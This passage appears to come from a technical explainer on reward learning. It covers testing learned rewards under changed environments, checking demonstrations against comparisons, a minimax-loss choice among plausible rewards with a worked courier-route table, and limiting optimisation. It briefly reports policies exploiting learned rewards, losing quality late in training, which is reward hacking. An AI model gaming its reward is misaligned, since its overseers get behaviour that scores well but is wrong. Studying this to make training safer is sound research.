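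*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that closely matched the true reward in the gridworld where it was trained, even though it had learned a different rule. In a changed gridworld, it would have led the policy to an object that destroyed the goal. In another, a second goal distorted its scores, but the resulting policy was still good. Teams should look at the behaviour a reward produces as well as its scores.

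The most useful changes to test are those the policy will encounter in use and those that separate features that always appeared together in the training data. Passing such a test is evidence only about the changes the team tried.

### Testing one kind of data with the other

Demonstrations and comparisons are both evidence about the same reward, so a team can learn the reward from one and test it on the other. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write both as constraints on that reward. These constraints resemble Larian and colleagues' inequalities for comparisons and Kim and colleagues' limits on how much a demonstrator loses.

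The team can test a reward learned from demonstrations by counting how many comparisons it gets right, including comparisons of two poor attempts. If the reward was learned from comparisons, the team instead calculates how far a good demonstrator's choices fall short of the best option under that reward. Suppose comparisons give the courier a λ of 0.5, so that route A totals 12 minutes and route C totals 14. If the operator demonstrates C, her choice is 2 minutes worse than A. If the team is confident that her choices are never more than 1 minute worse than the best route, the reward and the demonstration can't both be right.

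A conflict between the preference feedback and the demonstrations doesn't show which is wrong. The learned reward can also be wrong when they agree, because both may lack examples of some situation, such as stairs, or because the same person may have made the same mistake in both.

### Acting when several rewards still fit

A reward can pass these checks while others that fit the data equally well would lead to different behaviour. The usual approach is to pick one of them and optimise it. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the behaviour whose largest possible loss is smallest:

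choice = the behaviour x that minimises [the largest loss of x under any reward that still fits]

Suppose the courier's data narrows λ only to between 1 and 4. The table gives the minutes lost on each route compared with the best route. Each route's largest loss is at one end of the range.

| Route | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 4 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
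| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A learner that happened to pick λ = 1 could choose route A and lose 6 minutes a trip. Choosing route C loses at most 1 minute a trip, so if that loss is acceptable, the team can stop collecting data.

If it isn't, the team should collect data that distinguishes between the remaining rewards. Asking the operator to compare A with E splits the range at 2.5. If she prefers A, route B can lose at most half a minute, and if she prefers E, route D can lose at most half a minute. An error-free demonstration would narrow the range further, but a clumsy remote control could cause errors that make the demonstration misleading.

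Lazzati and Metelli tested their approach on a toy problem, using six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly someone preferred one policy to another. Among the rewards consistent with this feedback, the estimate ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback wasn't enough to tell which policy the person preferred. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

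The algorithm handles only this kind of estimate, in small environments, and its guarantee fails if the data wrongly excludes the true reward. When the reward model is a neural network, a team can train several and choose behaviour that scores acceptably on all of them. This is only an approximation, because the models may share a mistake.

The remaining option is to optimise less. Choosing the best of 10 answers instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of picking a bad one from 63% to 1%. When training a policy, the best version to keep may be an early one. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, policies trained using reasoning judges lost an average of 130 rating points between their peak and the end of training, and the largest policy peaked after about 130 of 460 steps.

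### Results that call for the other kind of data

A team that learned its reward from demonstrations should collect comparisons if:

- the reward ranks poor attempts in the wrong order;
- people prefer an attempt that the reward scores below a demonstration;
- rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well disagree about situations the demonstrators never entered.

A team that learned its reward from comparisons should collect demonstrations if:

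- new policies never find behaviour that scores well, even with other training settings;
- people prefer a competent demonstration to the policy's attempts, but the reward ranks it lower;
- raters can't reliably judge the optimised policy's attempts, but experts can still do the task well.
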